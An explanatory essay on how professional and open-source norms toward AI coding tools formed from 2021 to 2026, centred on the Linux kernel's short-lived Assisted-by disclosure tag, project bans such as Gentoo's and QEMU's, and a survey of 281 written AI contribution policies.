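# How professional software engineering norms toward AI coding tools formed and shifted, 2021 to 2026

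## What a professional norm is, and how coding tools changed from 2021 to 2026

In 2021 programmers gained a new kind of tool that could propose working code from a comment or the first few words of a line. These tools used language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. By 2025 such tools could take a task in ordinary English, edit the files, run the tests and return a finished change.

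Professional programmers then had to settle whether they could submit code they had not written, whether they had to say so, and who was responsible when it broke. Their trade had no ready answers. Employers, professional bodies and open-source projects (groups that develop software in public and let anyone reuse it under a licence) wrote some answers down, while others took the form of professional norms. A professional norm is a rule of behaviour that people who do a certain kind of work follow because they expect others in that work to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not.

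### Norms, habits and written rules

Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but this is not a norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives this example in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society*. She would brush her teeth whatever other people did, but she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Someone who only watched behaviour would see two regular patterns and miss the difference, which lies in what a person would do if her expectations changed.

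By Bicchieri's definition, a rule is a social norm in a population, for a given type of situation, when enough members meet two conditions. First, they know that the rule exists and applies to that situation. Second, they prefer to follow it, but only if they believe that enough other people follow it (she calls this an empirical expectation) and that enough other people expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people must also believe that others may punish or reward them. The definition applies to situations of mixed motives, where following the rule goes against the individual's interest but the group gains if everybody follows it.

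A norm can therefore exist even if few people obey it, so long as enough of them would obey if they thought others did. What people do can also differ from what they approve of, and Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, showed that behaviour depends on which of the two a person has in mind. They put handbills on car windscreens in a hospital garage and watched whether 139 returning drivers threw them on the floor. The floor was either clean or full of litter, and half the drivers first saw a stranger drop a handbill. When the floor was littered, 54% of the drivers who saw this littered too, against 32% of those who did not. When it was clean, the figures were 6% and 14%. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own, but the reversal between the two conditions is. Americans widely disapproved of littering, yet the state of the floor still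 influenced whether these drivers littered.

A written policy differs from a norm. It can create or record one, but it can also go unread. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, observes that although contracts formally govern relations at work, reputation and personal advantage usually influence them more, and the penalties are informal, such as gossip and blacklisting. A manager also can't repeal a norm as she would a policy. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), holds that there is no simple way to change a norm deliberately. Yet norms sometimes collapse quickly, as the one that tolerated smoking in public did.

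### How a change gets into a program

Professional programmers rarely alter a shared program directly. They edit a copy and then open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge their change into the shared version. Automated tests usually run first. Someone other than the author then does a code review, which means reading the change, asking questions, requesting corrections, and approving it or declining to. In a company, the reviewer is normally a colleague. In an open-source project, a maintainer decides which changes to accept, and is often a volunteer who may never have met the author. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, follow much the same steps by email and call the proposed change a patch.

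Code review goes faster when the reviewer can assume that the author understands the code, because the reviewer then only has to look for mistakes. Otherwise, she also has to work out what the code is for and whether anybody has thought about it.

When merged code turns out to be faulty, colleagues look first to the author, whose name stays on the change in the project's history. The reviewer who approved it shares some of the blame. An employer bears the commercial cost, and in an open-source project the maintainer may have to deal with the fault after the author has disappeared.

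Linux kernel developers made one part of this formal in May 2004, according to the eLinux wiki page *Developer Certificate Of Origin*. The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) is a contributor's signed statement that they have the right to submit the code. Contributors sign by adding a "Signed-off-by" line to the patch, and maintainers cannot merge code into the main version without one, according to the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports kernel development. The certificate covers the code's origin and licence, but not whether the code works.

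Kernel developers added something closer to such a promise for AI-written code. *AI Coding Assistants*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, bars AI agents from adding the sign-off because only a human can legally certify the DCO. The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check its licensing, add their own sign-off, and take full responsibility.

### Whether to tell the reviewer

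Programmers who use coding agents can face the mixed motives in Bicchieri's definition when they decide whether to say so. A coding agent is an AI tool that plans and carries out a programming task over many steps, running commands and editing files itself. Suppose an agent has written a fix for a kernel bug, and a programmer has read and tested the fix and is about to send it under her own name. She has a reason not to mention the agent, since a reviewer who knows may read with more suspicion or put the patch aside. But reviewers as a group would be better off if everybody disclosed their use of agents, because they could then choose where to look hardest.

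From April 2026, Linux kernel contributors had a written rule on disclosing AI use. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a summit of kernel maintainers in late 2025, where the developer Sasha Levin pressed for a documented consensus. He promised to write down the result but did not commit to enforcing it. Under the rule, which was released with Linux 7.0, contributors were to add an "Assisted-by" line to the patch, naming the AI tool and the model.

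Many contributors did not know the rule, according to a later proposal by Levin described in Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Of 18,533 commits (recorded changes) in the run-up to Linux 7.3, about 10% carried the disclosure line, and some contributors left it off deliberately. Developers believe that AI was used in much more than 10% of commits, but nobody has measured this, so the compliance rate is unknown. It would be about 20% if AI contributed to half of the commits, and about 50% if it contributed to a fifth.

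In July 2026, kernel reviewers disagreed about whether contributors should include a line in their patches disclosing AI use. The kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the line because people did not use it consistently, it gave AI companies free advertising, and nobody had made clear what the information was for. Pinchart (2026), replying to Layton's *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, pointed out that a separate kernel document still asked contributors to disclose. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, wanted to keep the line and said he already found it useful. Hildenbrand (2026), in the same discussion, found it little help because a patch without the line might still have involved AI, and the line did not explain how AI had been used. Corbet (2026), introducing the patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, mentioned that at least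 one maintainer was deleting the lines before applying patches.

The rule included a warning that omitting the line might "impede the acceptance of your work". A developer in a related thread replied that nobody could enforce this, because authors can deny using AI and reviewers have no definite proof.

So the programmer has weak grounds for thinking that others disclose, mixed grounds for thinking that they expect her to, and little to fear. On Bicchieri's account, someone whose willingness depends on those expectations will probably leave the line off. Someone who would disclose regardless, because she thinks concealment is dishonest, is acting on a moral conviction. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet, noted how easy it is to set up an agent to add the line itself, and a programmer who has done that may only be following a default setting. All three programmers could leave the same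 record in the project's history.

Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may last longer than others because nobody sees the breaches, but may decay very quickly once people learn how common breaches are. The kernel case fits this loosely. By October 2026, with the 10% figure in circulation, Kroah-Hartman had changed sides and several other prominent maintainers supported removal. But Layton had made his argument months before that count, and only part of it concerned compliance. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, argued instead that developers should understand their code and that it doesn't matter which tools they used. Linuxiac reported on 16 October that the removal had not yet been merged. The published guidance now has no section on attribution.

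Even with the line dropped, maintainers "still want to know about how a patch was created", according to a report from the Linux news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post hostile to the change. They suggested that authors explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. That would address Hildenbrand's complaint better than the old line did, but it does not help with the problem of proof.

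### Three generations of tools

A programmer in 2021 was unlikely to face this choice, because the tools of the time did not write whole patches. GitHub Copilot, which drew early objections from open-source developers, worked as autocomplete. It suggested the rest of a line or function inside the editor, and the programmer pressed a key to accept it. She still decided what to build, broke the work into pieces, and saw each fragment as it went in, so authorship was unclear only for a few lines at a time.

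Chat tools arrived in late 2022 with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Programmers could describe a problem, get back a complete function with an explanation, and paste in the error message if it failed. They copied the code into their project, adapted it and ran it themselves. Because the chat took place outside the project, the project's history didn't show where the code came from unless the programmer noted it. Autocomplete and chat tools are both coding assistants, AI tools that suggest or write code while a person directs each step.

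Agents spread in 2025 and took over most of those steps. On 2 February that year, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described a way of working he called "vibe coding". "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore," he wrote. A diff shows what has changed in the code. Taken literally, this meant the human only made the request and checked whether the result ran.

Actual practice was less extreme. For *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) searched YouTube and Twitch that spring for recordings of people who said they were vibe coding, and closely analysed five videos totalling about eight and a half hours. The programmers scanned the generated code quickly, tried out the application, edited some code by hand and mixed their own debugging with the AI's. They needed expertise to judge the output and to know when to take over. The sample is tiny, dates from the first months of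 agent use, favours people who narrate their work well and includes nobody without programming skill.

Under the Linux kernel's current guidance, an AI assistant that looks for bugs must try to reproduce any non-trivial bug it finds, write a fix, build and check it, commit it with a detailed message and identify the right maintainers. It must never send anything itself; the human reviews, signs and sends the result. The tool has to do this much because, according to the kernel documentation, maintainers lose too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

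Reviewers have also begun to delegate work to AI. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that kernel developers run several AI models on each patch to filter out problems that a model has invented. In the autocomplete and chat years, a reviewer could assume that a person had at least handled the code. Now that agents both write and review code, a patch could in principle reach a maintainer before any person has read it closely, which is why the duty to review before signing is now so important.

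### Timeline

- **June 2021:** GitHub releases a preview of Copilot.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **December 2022:** Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, bans answers written with ChatGPT.
- **April 2024:** Gentoo, a Linux distribution, bans AI-generated contributions.
- **February 2025:** Karpathy coins "vibe coding".
- **April 2025:** The chief executive of Shopify, an e-commerce company, tells staff that he expects them to use AI.
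- **Late 2025:** Linux kernel maintainers agree on human accountability and disclosure.
- **January 2026:** The curl project, which makes a widely used data-transfer tool, ends its payments for bug reports.
- **April 2026:** Linux 7.0 comes out with written rules on AI assistance.
- **July 2026:** Kernel developers propose dropping the disclosure line.
- **October 2026:** Leading kernel maintainers back its removal.

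### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody can observe an expectation directly, so evidence about norms is indirect. Written rules show what the people in charge of a project or company want from others, and often what has recently bothered them, but not whether anyone complies. Researchers can use surveys to measure both approval and behaviour, but to measure normative expectations they must ask respondents what they think their colleagues expect. Repository records, the stored history of commits and pull requests, show what people did on a very large scale, but omit whatever they chose not to disclose. In experiments, researchers can show the same code to different reviewers, tell only some of them that AI wrote it, and so measure the disapproval that an author might fear. Incidents show whom people blame when something goes wrong and which rule they cite, but the public hears mostly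 about the spectacular ones.

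## Open-source projects and developer communities: early objections, bans and conditional acceptance

Open-source developers objected early to AI coding tools, largely because GitHub had trained Copilot on their code. Most open-source licences require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name and the licence text with it. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux kernel, also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release the source code on the same terms. If a tool reproduced such code without its licence, the next user could not tell that these conditions applied.

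### Copilot's reception in 2021 and 2022

When GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, Nat Friedman, then its chief executive, wrote that training on public data was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He added that the output belonged to whoever operated the tool, "just like with a compiler". Within days, a developer posted a recording in which Copilot reproduced a famous routine from the video game Quake III, including its comments, and then suggested the wrong licence for it. GitHub estimated that about 0.1% of suggestions contained passages identical to the training data. At that rate, a programmer who accepts several thousand suggestions a year should expect a few with copied passages.

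In July 2021 the Free Software Foundation, the non-profit that publishes the GPL, called for white papers on Copilot and offered $500 for each one it published. It already considered Copilot "unacceptable and unjust" because it depended on proprietary software and ran on somebody else's servers, where users could not study or change it. The foundation objected to many non-AI products for the same reason. It left open the copyright questions, including whether training infringed copyright and whether the output could violate the GPL, and published five papers on them in February 2022.

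The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that provides a legal home for open-source projects, spent about a year asking GitHub which court decisions supported Friedman's claim, which repositories were in the training data, and why Microsoft, GitHub's owner, had not trained Copilot on Windows and Office code if training was harmless. GitHub did not answer. In June 2022, just after GitHub began charging for Copilot, the Conservancy launched a campaign called "Give Up GitHub". It stopped using the site itself and refused new member projects that had no long-term plan to leave.

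Few large projects left GitHub at the time. The programming language project Zig moved to the non-profit host Codeberg in November 2025, and Gentoo announced a similar move soon afterwards. Both complained about GitHub's promotion of Copilot.

In November 2022, anonymous programmers filed *Doe v. GitHub*, a proposed class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI on behalf of everyone in their position. They relied mainly on breach of the open-source licences and on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing authors' names and licence terms from copies of their work. They did not sue for copyright infringement itself. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claims under the act in June 2024, holding that it covered only identical copies and that the plaintiffs had not shown Copilot making identical copies of their code. He let the licence claim continue, but paused the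 case so that the plaintiffs could ask the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, whether copies must be identical. The appeal was still pending at the end of 2025. Neither answer would settle whether training on licensed code is lawful, so open-source projects wrote their rules without a ruling on the question that worried many of them most.

At this stage, the critics were objecting to GitHub's conduct, and hardly anyone had proposed rules for programmers who accepted AI suggestions.

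### Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT answers

Stack Overflow's moderators temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released it. They explained that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low", while the answers looked plausible and took almost no effort to produce. They did not cite copyright. People who could not or would not check the answers were posting thousands of them, and volunteers with some expertise had to read each one closely to find the mistakes. Programmers later called this kind of material "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI output that is submitted in volume, looks plausible and takes a lot of work to check.

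Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT posts soon became hard to enforce because it was difficult to prove that a post was AI-generated. In May 2023 the company that owns the site told its volunteer moderators to stop removing posts merely because they suspected AI use, arguing that detection software wrongly flagged too many human authors. Moderators went on strike in June, saying the instruction made the ban impossible to apply. In August the two sides agreed on which kinds of evidence moderators could use. The ban, originally described as temporary, stayed in place, and moderators extended it to all generative AI.

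The complaint about accuracy was based on ChatGPT in 2022, so it is weak evidence about current models. Objections to the lack of effort remain more relevant, because people can submit a better model's output without reading it just as easily.

### Four bans and their grounds

Gentoo's council voted 6 to 0 on 14 April 2024 to forbid contributions made with the help of language models. Michał Górny, the developer who had proposed the ban that February, argued that the copyright status of the output was unclear. He also argued that models produced plausible nonsense, and that although a careful person could get good help from them, Gentoo could not count on every contributor to be careful. His third objection was ethical, and concerned the companies' use of other people's work, their consumption of energy and water, and the effects on jobs. The council allowed for revisiting the ban if a tool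 raised none of these concerns. Better models could resolve the objection about quality and a court might settle the one about copyright, but neither would resolve the ethical objection.

NetBSD, an operating system related to the original Unix, changed its guidelines for committers in May 2024. Under the new rule, code from a language model "is presumed to be tainted", and nobody may commit it without written approval from the core group that runs the project. NetBSD developers already used "tainted" for code whose licence was in doubt. Such code particularly worries them because NetBSD's permissive licence lets companies reuse the code without publishing their changes, and accidentally included GPL code would bring in conditions that those companies had not accepted.

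QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, banned AI-generated contributions in June 2025 on the basis of the Developer Certificate of Origin, which its contributors sign, as kernel developers do. QEMU's maintainers concluded that a contributor could not credibly certify code whose copyright and licence status was legally unsettled. They still allowed people to use AI for research, debugging and analysis if none of its output ended up in the contribution. In September 2025 Paolo Bonzini, a long-standing QEMU developer, proposed an exception for mechanical changes, such as renaming something throughout the code. The exception would keep the legal argument, because such changes contain little creative content that anyone could own.

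Zig has the broadest of these rules. Its code of conduct forbids using language models for bug reports, pull requests and comments on the bug tracker, even for translation. Its developers are more concerned that contributors learn from writing code than about code ownership.

All four bans were in force at the end of 2025, and other projects have adopted new ones since, so projects did not simply start with bans and then relax them. GCC, a compiler widely used to build Linux, has banned significant AI-generated changes, according to a related headline in OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026), a Russian news report on the kernel dispute. System76, a company that sells Linux computers, banned AI-generated content from its COSMIC desktop, according to a ZDNet report quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds On Why AI Works For Him* (2026).

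### Debian, Fedora and LLVM

Debian, one of the largest volunteer-run Linux distributions, has struggled to decide whether to accept AI-assisted contributions. Its developers discussed following Gentoo's ban in May 2024 but dropped the matter, and some argued that they already had ways to deal with bad contributions. In February 2026 Lucas Nussbaum, a former project leader, drafted a resolution that would have allowed AI-assisted work if contributors disclosed substantial use, understood what they submitted and took responsibility for it. The discussion ended in March without a vote. With no project-wide rule, individual maintainers were left to decide for their own packages.

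Fedora's council approved a policy in October 2025 that allows AI-assisted contributions. Contributors must take responsibility for everything they submit, and must disclose AI use when a significant part of a contribution is unedited AI output. Reviewers may also use AI, but it may not make the final judgement on a contribution.

LLVM, a collection of components for building compilers, adopted its AI policy in January 2026. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review the output before asking anyone else to, and be able to answer questions about it. Agents may not act in the project's spaces without human approval. LLVM's developers also borrowed a test from the writer Nadia Eghbal, that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. This test addresses the problem that Stack Overflow's moderators had described, and it applies equally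 to bad patches written by hand.

### The Linux kernel

Linux kernel developers had no rule on AI in June 2025, when Sasha Levin gave a conference talk on using language models in kernel work. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and reports for LWN, covered the talk in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (2025). He wrote that there were not yet any stories about "the vibe-coding of new memory-management algorithms". But Levin told the audience that a model had written one entire patch already merged under his name, which he had reviewed and tested. The patch contained no notice to reviewers that a model had written it.

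In July, Levin posted configuration files that would make coding assistants follow the kernel's procedures. The developer Lorenzo Stoakes wanted a policy first, as LWN reported, and agreed with his colleague Vlastimil Babka that merging the files without one would publicly signal that AI-generated patches were welcome. Stoakes also wanted the policy to let individual maintainers refuse such patches. David Alan Gilbert suggested that month that authors disclose generated code with a tag, a line in a fixed format at the end of the commit message. In the discussion of Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that disclosure belonged in the cover letter. The maintainers came to agree with him fifteen months later, after one rule had failed.

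Some developers doubted that AI needed its own rules. In November 2025 Torvalds argued that the documentation should "not aim to treat AI as anything special at all", as quoted by Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*. That month, Hansen (2025), in *[PATCH] [v2] Documentation*, posted a companion guideline on tool-generated content with a similar assurance that it contained no fundamentally new rules.

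The 2025 Maintainers Summit, an invitation-only meeting of senior developers, discussed AI tools in kernel development in Tokyo in December. LWN's account, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Toward a policy for machine-learning tools in kernel development*, reports agreement on human accountability and disclosure. Participants also agreed that patches produced by a machine with no human involvement are unwelcome, and that maintainers may accept or reject machine-generated work as they see fit. Levin, in *[PATCH] README*, then wrote the first draft of the rules so that coding assistants as well as people could read them.

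In January 2026 Stoakes pressed for wording aimed at AI slop. Torvalds answered that documentation would never solve the problem because people who send slop do not label it, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). The text released with Linux 7.0 has no such wording.

#### Why an AI may not sign

The prohibition on AI sign-offs exists because the signer certifies that she wrote the code and has the right to submit it under the project's licence, or that she received it from a source that gives her that right. A model has no legal standing to certify this, and nobody can sue it or question it years later if the certification proves false.

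The rule also has a practical use, because an agent that writes the commit message could easily add the sign-off line too, and a patch could then carry the certification of a person who had never read it. A person who adds the line herself may still not have read the code, but she is then responsible for the false statement.

#### The life of the Assisted-by tag

Besides the AI tool and the model, the original tag could list specialised analysis programs. Under the Linux kernel documentation released with Linux 7.0, contributors were not supposed to list basic tools such as compilers and text editors, so whoever wrote that rule evidently did not consider a language model a basic tool.

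Corbet recalled on 1 July 2026 that developers had wanted to record the model so that they could find the affected commits if a court ruled against a particular model, or if one turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw. He would not guess whether either use would ever matter. The same day, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). In the patch, he made the same complaint about free advertising that Layton raised a day later.

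The change gave up the copyright argument for the tag, because "LLM" would not identify which commits to examine if a court ruled against one company's model. The tag could still inform reviewers. Two developers in the July discussion said they used it to decide how to review a patch and, in one case, how urgently. Another participant asked how much help should trigger the tag, contrasting a patch that a model wrote in one go with one that a model wrote and the author reviewed carefully. The document did not set a threshold. Ryabitsev had been adding notes such as "design, codegen, tests" to his own tags, which would have given reviewers some idea of how much a model had helped.

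Corbet was nervous about applying Brauner's patch because the policy had come from the Technical Advisory Board, an elected group of kernel developers, and he did not think it was his role to set it. He also asked whether the shorter tag would persuade the maintainer who was deleting the tags to stop. Because of those deletions, an author who followed the rule can look in the project's history like one who ignored it, so the published counts are minimums. The short form appears to have been in use by October, when Linuxiac described the tag that way.

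Meanwhile, the share of tagged commits was rising. Corbet counted 706 tagged commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. The figure for Linux 7.3 was 1,884, or about 10%. More people may have been following the rule, or more may have been using AI.

At the Prague summit on 8 October 2026, Dave Airlie, who maintains the Linux kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used language models. Linux Stans, drawing on Corbet's report of the meeting, says few disclosed it because some didn't know the rule, some feared a backlash against people who use AI, and few maintainers asked. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit using AI, and he worried that a compulsory disclosure tag might put them off the tools altogether. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful, but most attendees did not.

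The developer Laurent Pinchart still wanted some way to set expectations about AI. Torvalds replied sarcastically on 13 October that people who wanted such rules should give up compilers and write in assembler. He ended by saying that the people he respected were "not the ones that shy away from using new and interesting tools", as quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Kernel developers might have expected disapproval for using AI in 2025, but the head of the project was now criticizing people who avoided it.

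Friedman used the compiler comparison in 2021 to argue about ownership, whereas Torvalds used it to argue about competence. The comparison is weaker than either man made it sound, because a compiler translates decisions the programmer has already made, while a programmer using a language model leaves some of those decisions to it. But Torvalds's conclusion that developers should understand their code does not depend on the comparison, and reviewers can test that understanding by asking questions.

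Reviewers could apply this standard to his own work that same week, when he posted ten patches meant to stop processors from slowing one another down when many of them read the same file. Anthropic's agent Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and he had run the benchmarks himself. One artificial benchmark ran 23 times faster, though he noted that no real workload would see such a gain. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in an unlucky order, and raised concerns about how the code released memory. Torvalds handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the problem before. Experienced kernel developers make such mistakes by hand too, so the episode is weak evidence against the tool, but it suggests that even a competent author's code needs review by somebody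 else.

### Copyright taint

At the Tokyo summit, the developer Steven Rostedt asked what would happen if the kernel accepted code from a model and a court ruled years later that the model violated copyright. The developers would face a large clean-up. Kroah-Hartman answered that the sign-off process should cover the legal side. Rostedt agreed that the submitter would be responsible, but he was still worried.

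QEMU's maintainers and Kroah-Hartman drew opposite conclusions from the same certificate because they needed different things from it. Kroah-Hartman needed a person who would answer for the code, while QEMU's maintainers needed the contributor's statement to be true, and a contributor can't check what a model learned from. A sign-off shifts the blame to the contributor, but the disputed code stays in the project. But maintainers have always accepted this risk from human contributors, who may also copy code from memory or from a former employer, and projects have relied on the certificate for two decades.

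Critics of the kernel's October decision fear nearly the opposite, that nobody will own the code. LPAR points out that US copyright does not protect purely AI-generated material, and that the Copyright Office asks applicants to identify the parts a human wrote. It argues that if nobody can tell which parts of Linux humans wrote, the GPL will become unenforceable. This goes too far, because the Office's guidance concerns applications to register a work, and human authors keep their rights in what they wrote, including some three decades of kernel code from before these tools existed. The concern is more reasonable for new components that are largely generated. But the old tag would have been poor evidence even for those, since most authors probably left it out and it did not show which lines a model had written.

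### Whether a ban can work if nobody can enforce it

In a comment on LWN's news item about the Gentoo vote, *Gentoo bans AI-created contributions*, a reader using the name drago01 (2024) predicted that attempts to ban language models were "going nowhere" and recommended rules on how to use them. But like bans, rules on use are hard to enforce. A reviewer can't see whether a contributor used AI or read its output, although her answers to his questions may show that she hadn't read it.

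Pinchart replied in October 2026 that a community should state its expectations even if some people will cheat, so that everyone knows what is acceptable (OpenNET summarises his case). In Bicchieri's terms, a written rule can create a normative expectation without any penalty. Kroah-Hartman had been willing to go further in July, when he wrote that he would ask authors he suspected and that if they lied, "that's on them", in an exchange with Layton.

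Lyude Paul, a kernel developer, suggested in a message that Corbet singled out on social media that written limits may be the only thing that lets some employees contribute responsibly without repercussions from their employers. Her argument does not depend on catching people who break the rules, because a programmer whose manager wants faster output can cite a project's rule more easily than her own scruples.

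The failure of the kernel's Assisted-by tag is weaker evidence against disclosure rules than it looks, because the developers never tried to enforce it. Hardly any maintainers asked about AI, at least one was deleting the answers, and Corbet told the summit to enforce the requirement or drop it. The developers can't verify that a sign-off is true either, but they do enforce it, since maintainers can easily see when it is missing and reject the patch. The Assisted-by tag could not be enforced this way, because a missing tag might mean that the author had not used AI.

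Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag at the summit, but the idea may be close to a solution. If every author had to declare whether they had used AI, maintainers could reject patches with no declaration, and anyone hiding their use of AI would have to lie rather than keep quiet. Some people would lie, and the Stack Overflow dispute shows how hard that is to prove from the text alone.

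### Training newcomers

Maintainers often spend more time on a beginner's first patch than it would take to write the change themselves, because some beginners become regular contributors and a few become maintainers. Loris Cro, who looks after community affairs for Zig, defends the project's AI ban on this ground and compares reviewing to poker, where one plays the person rather than the cards. If a beginner passes the reviewer's comments to an agent and sends back whatever it produces, the patch may improve, but the beginner learns very little. LLVM's developers accept this argument too. Their policy otherwise permits AI, but forbids it on issues labelled "good first issue", which they set aside for people to learn on.

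One reply is that beginners can learn a lot from an AI tool, and may learn faster by questioning it than by waiting for a busy volunteer. A ban on submitting the tool's output still allows this, explicitly so in QEMU's case. Zig's rule is harder on people who need the tool to write English, since it bars them from using it even to translate a comment.

According to the LWN report that LPAR quotes, Torvalds said at the Prague summit that it was time to make it harder for new people to contribute to the kernel, and that Kroah-Hartman and others should stop teaching them how. Torvalds's own method would be hard for a beginner to copy. He had needed six months to get good results from his AI tool, and he ends each session with a clean-up that takes a couple of hours, more than a free account allows. Asked whether this might shut out talented beginners, he said that the project wanted only serious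 developers, and that being serious included having enough resources. He also declined to share the instructions he had built up, because he thinks each developer has to go through the process of building their own.

LPAR predicts that kernel work will now need corporate backing, though prices could fall enough to prove it wrong. But if maintainers stop teaching, the project will depend more on developers who learned elsewhere, many of them at companies. Arnd Bergmann, another maintainer at the summit, thought Gleixner's tag would help him decide which contributors were worth spending time on, a use that would have suited Zig.

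## What 281 written AI policies require

Most projects with written rules on AI allow it, so Gentoo, NetBSD, QEMU and Zig are in the minority. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 281 written project policies on whether and how contributors may use AI. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions, usually on conditions, and 14.9% forbade it.

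### How the researchers found and classified the policies

The researchers started with the 2,000 GitHub repositories that had the most stars, a rough measure of popularity, leaving out inactive projects and copies of other projects. Only 33 had a separate AI policy file. Most of the rules were in general guides for contributors. Of these guides, 317 mentioned AI, and the researchers read them and found rules about it in 228. They also found rules in 34 files written for coding agents. Some repositories had rules in more than one place, so the total was 245 repositories. The researchers then added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organizations, including the Linux kernel, LLVM, Zig and the Apache Software Foundation.

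For each policy, the researchers recorded whether contributors may use AI for code, for communication, and for issues, bugs and security reports. They also recorded whether contributors must disclose AI use, how much human involvement the project requires, and whether the human is accountable. Each author classified a third of the policies. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 30 and agreed on 162 of 180 answers, or 90%. That rate isn't adjusted for chance agreement, which is likely to be common because so many of the answers are "no guidance". Still, classification errors are very unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 83% to 15%.

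### Permission and its conditions

| Use of AI for | Encouraged | Permitted | Forbidden | No guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 20 | 214 | 42 | 5 |
| Communication | 2 | 39 | 78 | 162 |
| Issues, bugs and security | 3 | 44 | 41 | 193 |

Only 15 policies forbid AI for every kind of contribution. One of them belongs to yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos.

The most common condition is a high level of human involvement, which 67.3% of the policies require. Contributors typically must review and test what the AI produced, understand it, and be able to answer questions about it. Nine policies require less. Gemini Voyager, for example, tells contributors that they "do not need to fully understand every line of code" an agent generates. In 43.4% of the policies, the human contributor is explicitly accountable for the submission. The rest don't mention accountability, perhaps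 because contributors were already responsible for their code.

Maintainers copy AI policies from one another, which makes the counts from these 281 policies weaker evidence of what each group of maintainers worked out for itself. RustPython's disclosure rule is worded almost identically to that of Ghostty, a terminal program. PROJ's *AI/LLM tool policy*, written for a library that converts map coordinates, shares whole passages with LLVM's policy. But copying may help a norm form, because a contributor who reads the same rule in several projects has reason to think that maintainers in general expect her to follow it.

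### What share of projects the figures describe

The researchers found a policy in only 245 of the 2,000 popular repositories, or 12%. The ban rate of 14.9% therefore applies only to projects with written policies. Even if all 42 bans on AI code had come from the 2,000 repositories, they would cover 2.1% of them, and explicit permission would cover less than 12%. The other 88% may have no policy, or may have one that the search missed, such as a policy on the project's website.

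The search probably also missed some opponents of AI because, apart from the 36 additions, it covered only GitHub. Zig had already left GitHub for Codeberg, which has since banned AI-generated contributions in its terms of service, according to Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose's *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026).

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, found a somewhat higher ban rate in a sample chosen differently, classifying 14 of 67 projects (20.9%) as prohibitionist. They began with highly starred repositories and followed links from one policy to the next, which favours policies that other projects cite. They also classified each project by its main reasoning, and the distinction between a ban and a condition was often unclear. Of the 40 projects that accepted AI under special rules, 43% still excluded something, such as pull requests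 written entirely by AI.

*The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, used a list compiled by hand. The list started with 32 organizations, grew to 70 by early March as readers sent in more, and later passed 80, of which 72 had formal policies. Most of these policies also permitted AI. Because the list depends on what readers happened to know, it can't yield a reliable ban rate. But RedMonk also rated the reasons behind each policy, which Hora and colleagues did not. It usually rated concern about quality and reviewers' time above copyright, though it acknowledges that other researchers might rate the policies differently. Bans had clustered in low-level system software, then spread to desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP and to the game engine LÖVE.

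### Why the rise from 78% to 83.3% is not a clean trend

An earlier study of 118 policies, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), found that 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions. Hora and colleagues cite the later figure of 83.3% as a sign that projects are not becoming more restrictive, but it is poor evidence that they are becoming more permissive.

The earlier study covered 1,000 repositories and did not search the files written for coding agents. Projects with such files probably have developers who use agents, so including those files may have raised the permissive share. Even with identical methods, a five-percentage-point difference between samples of this size could easily be due to chance.

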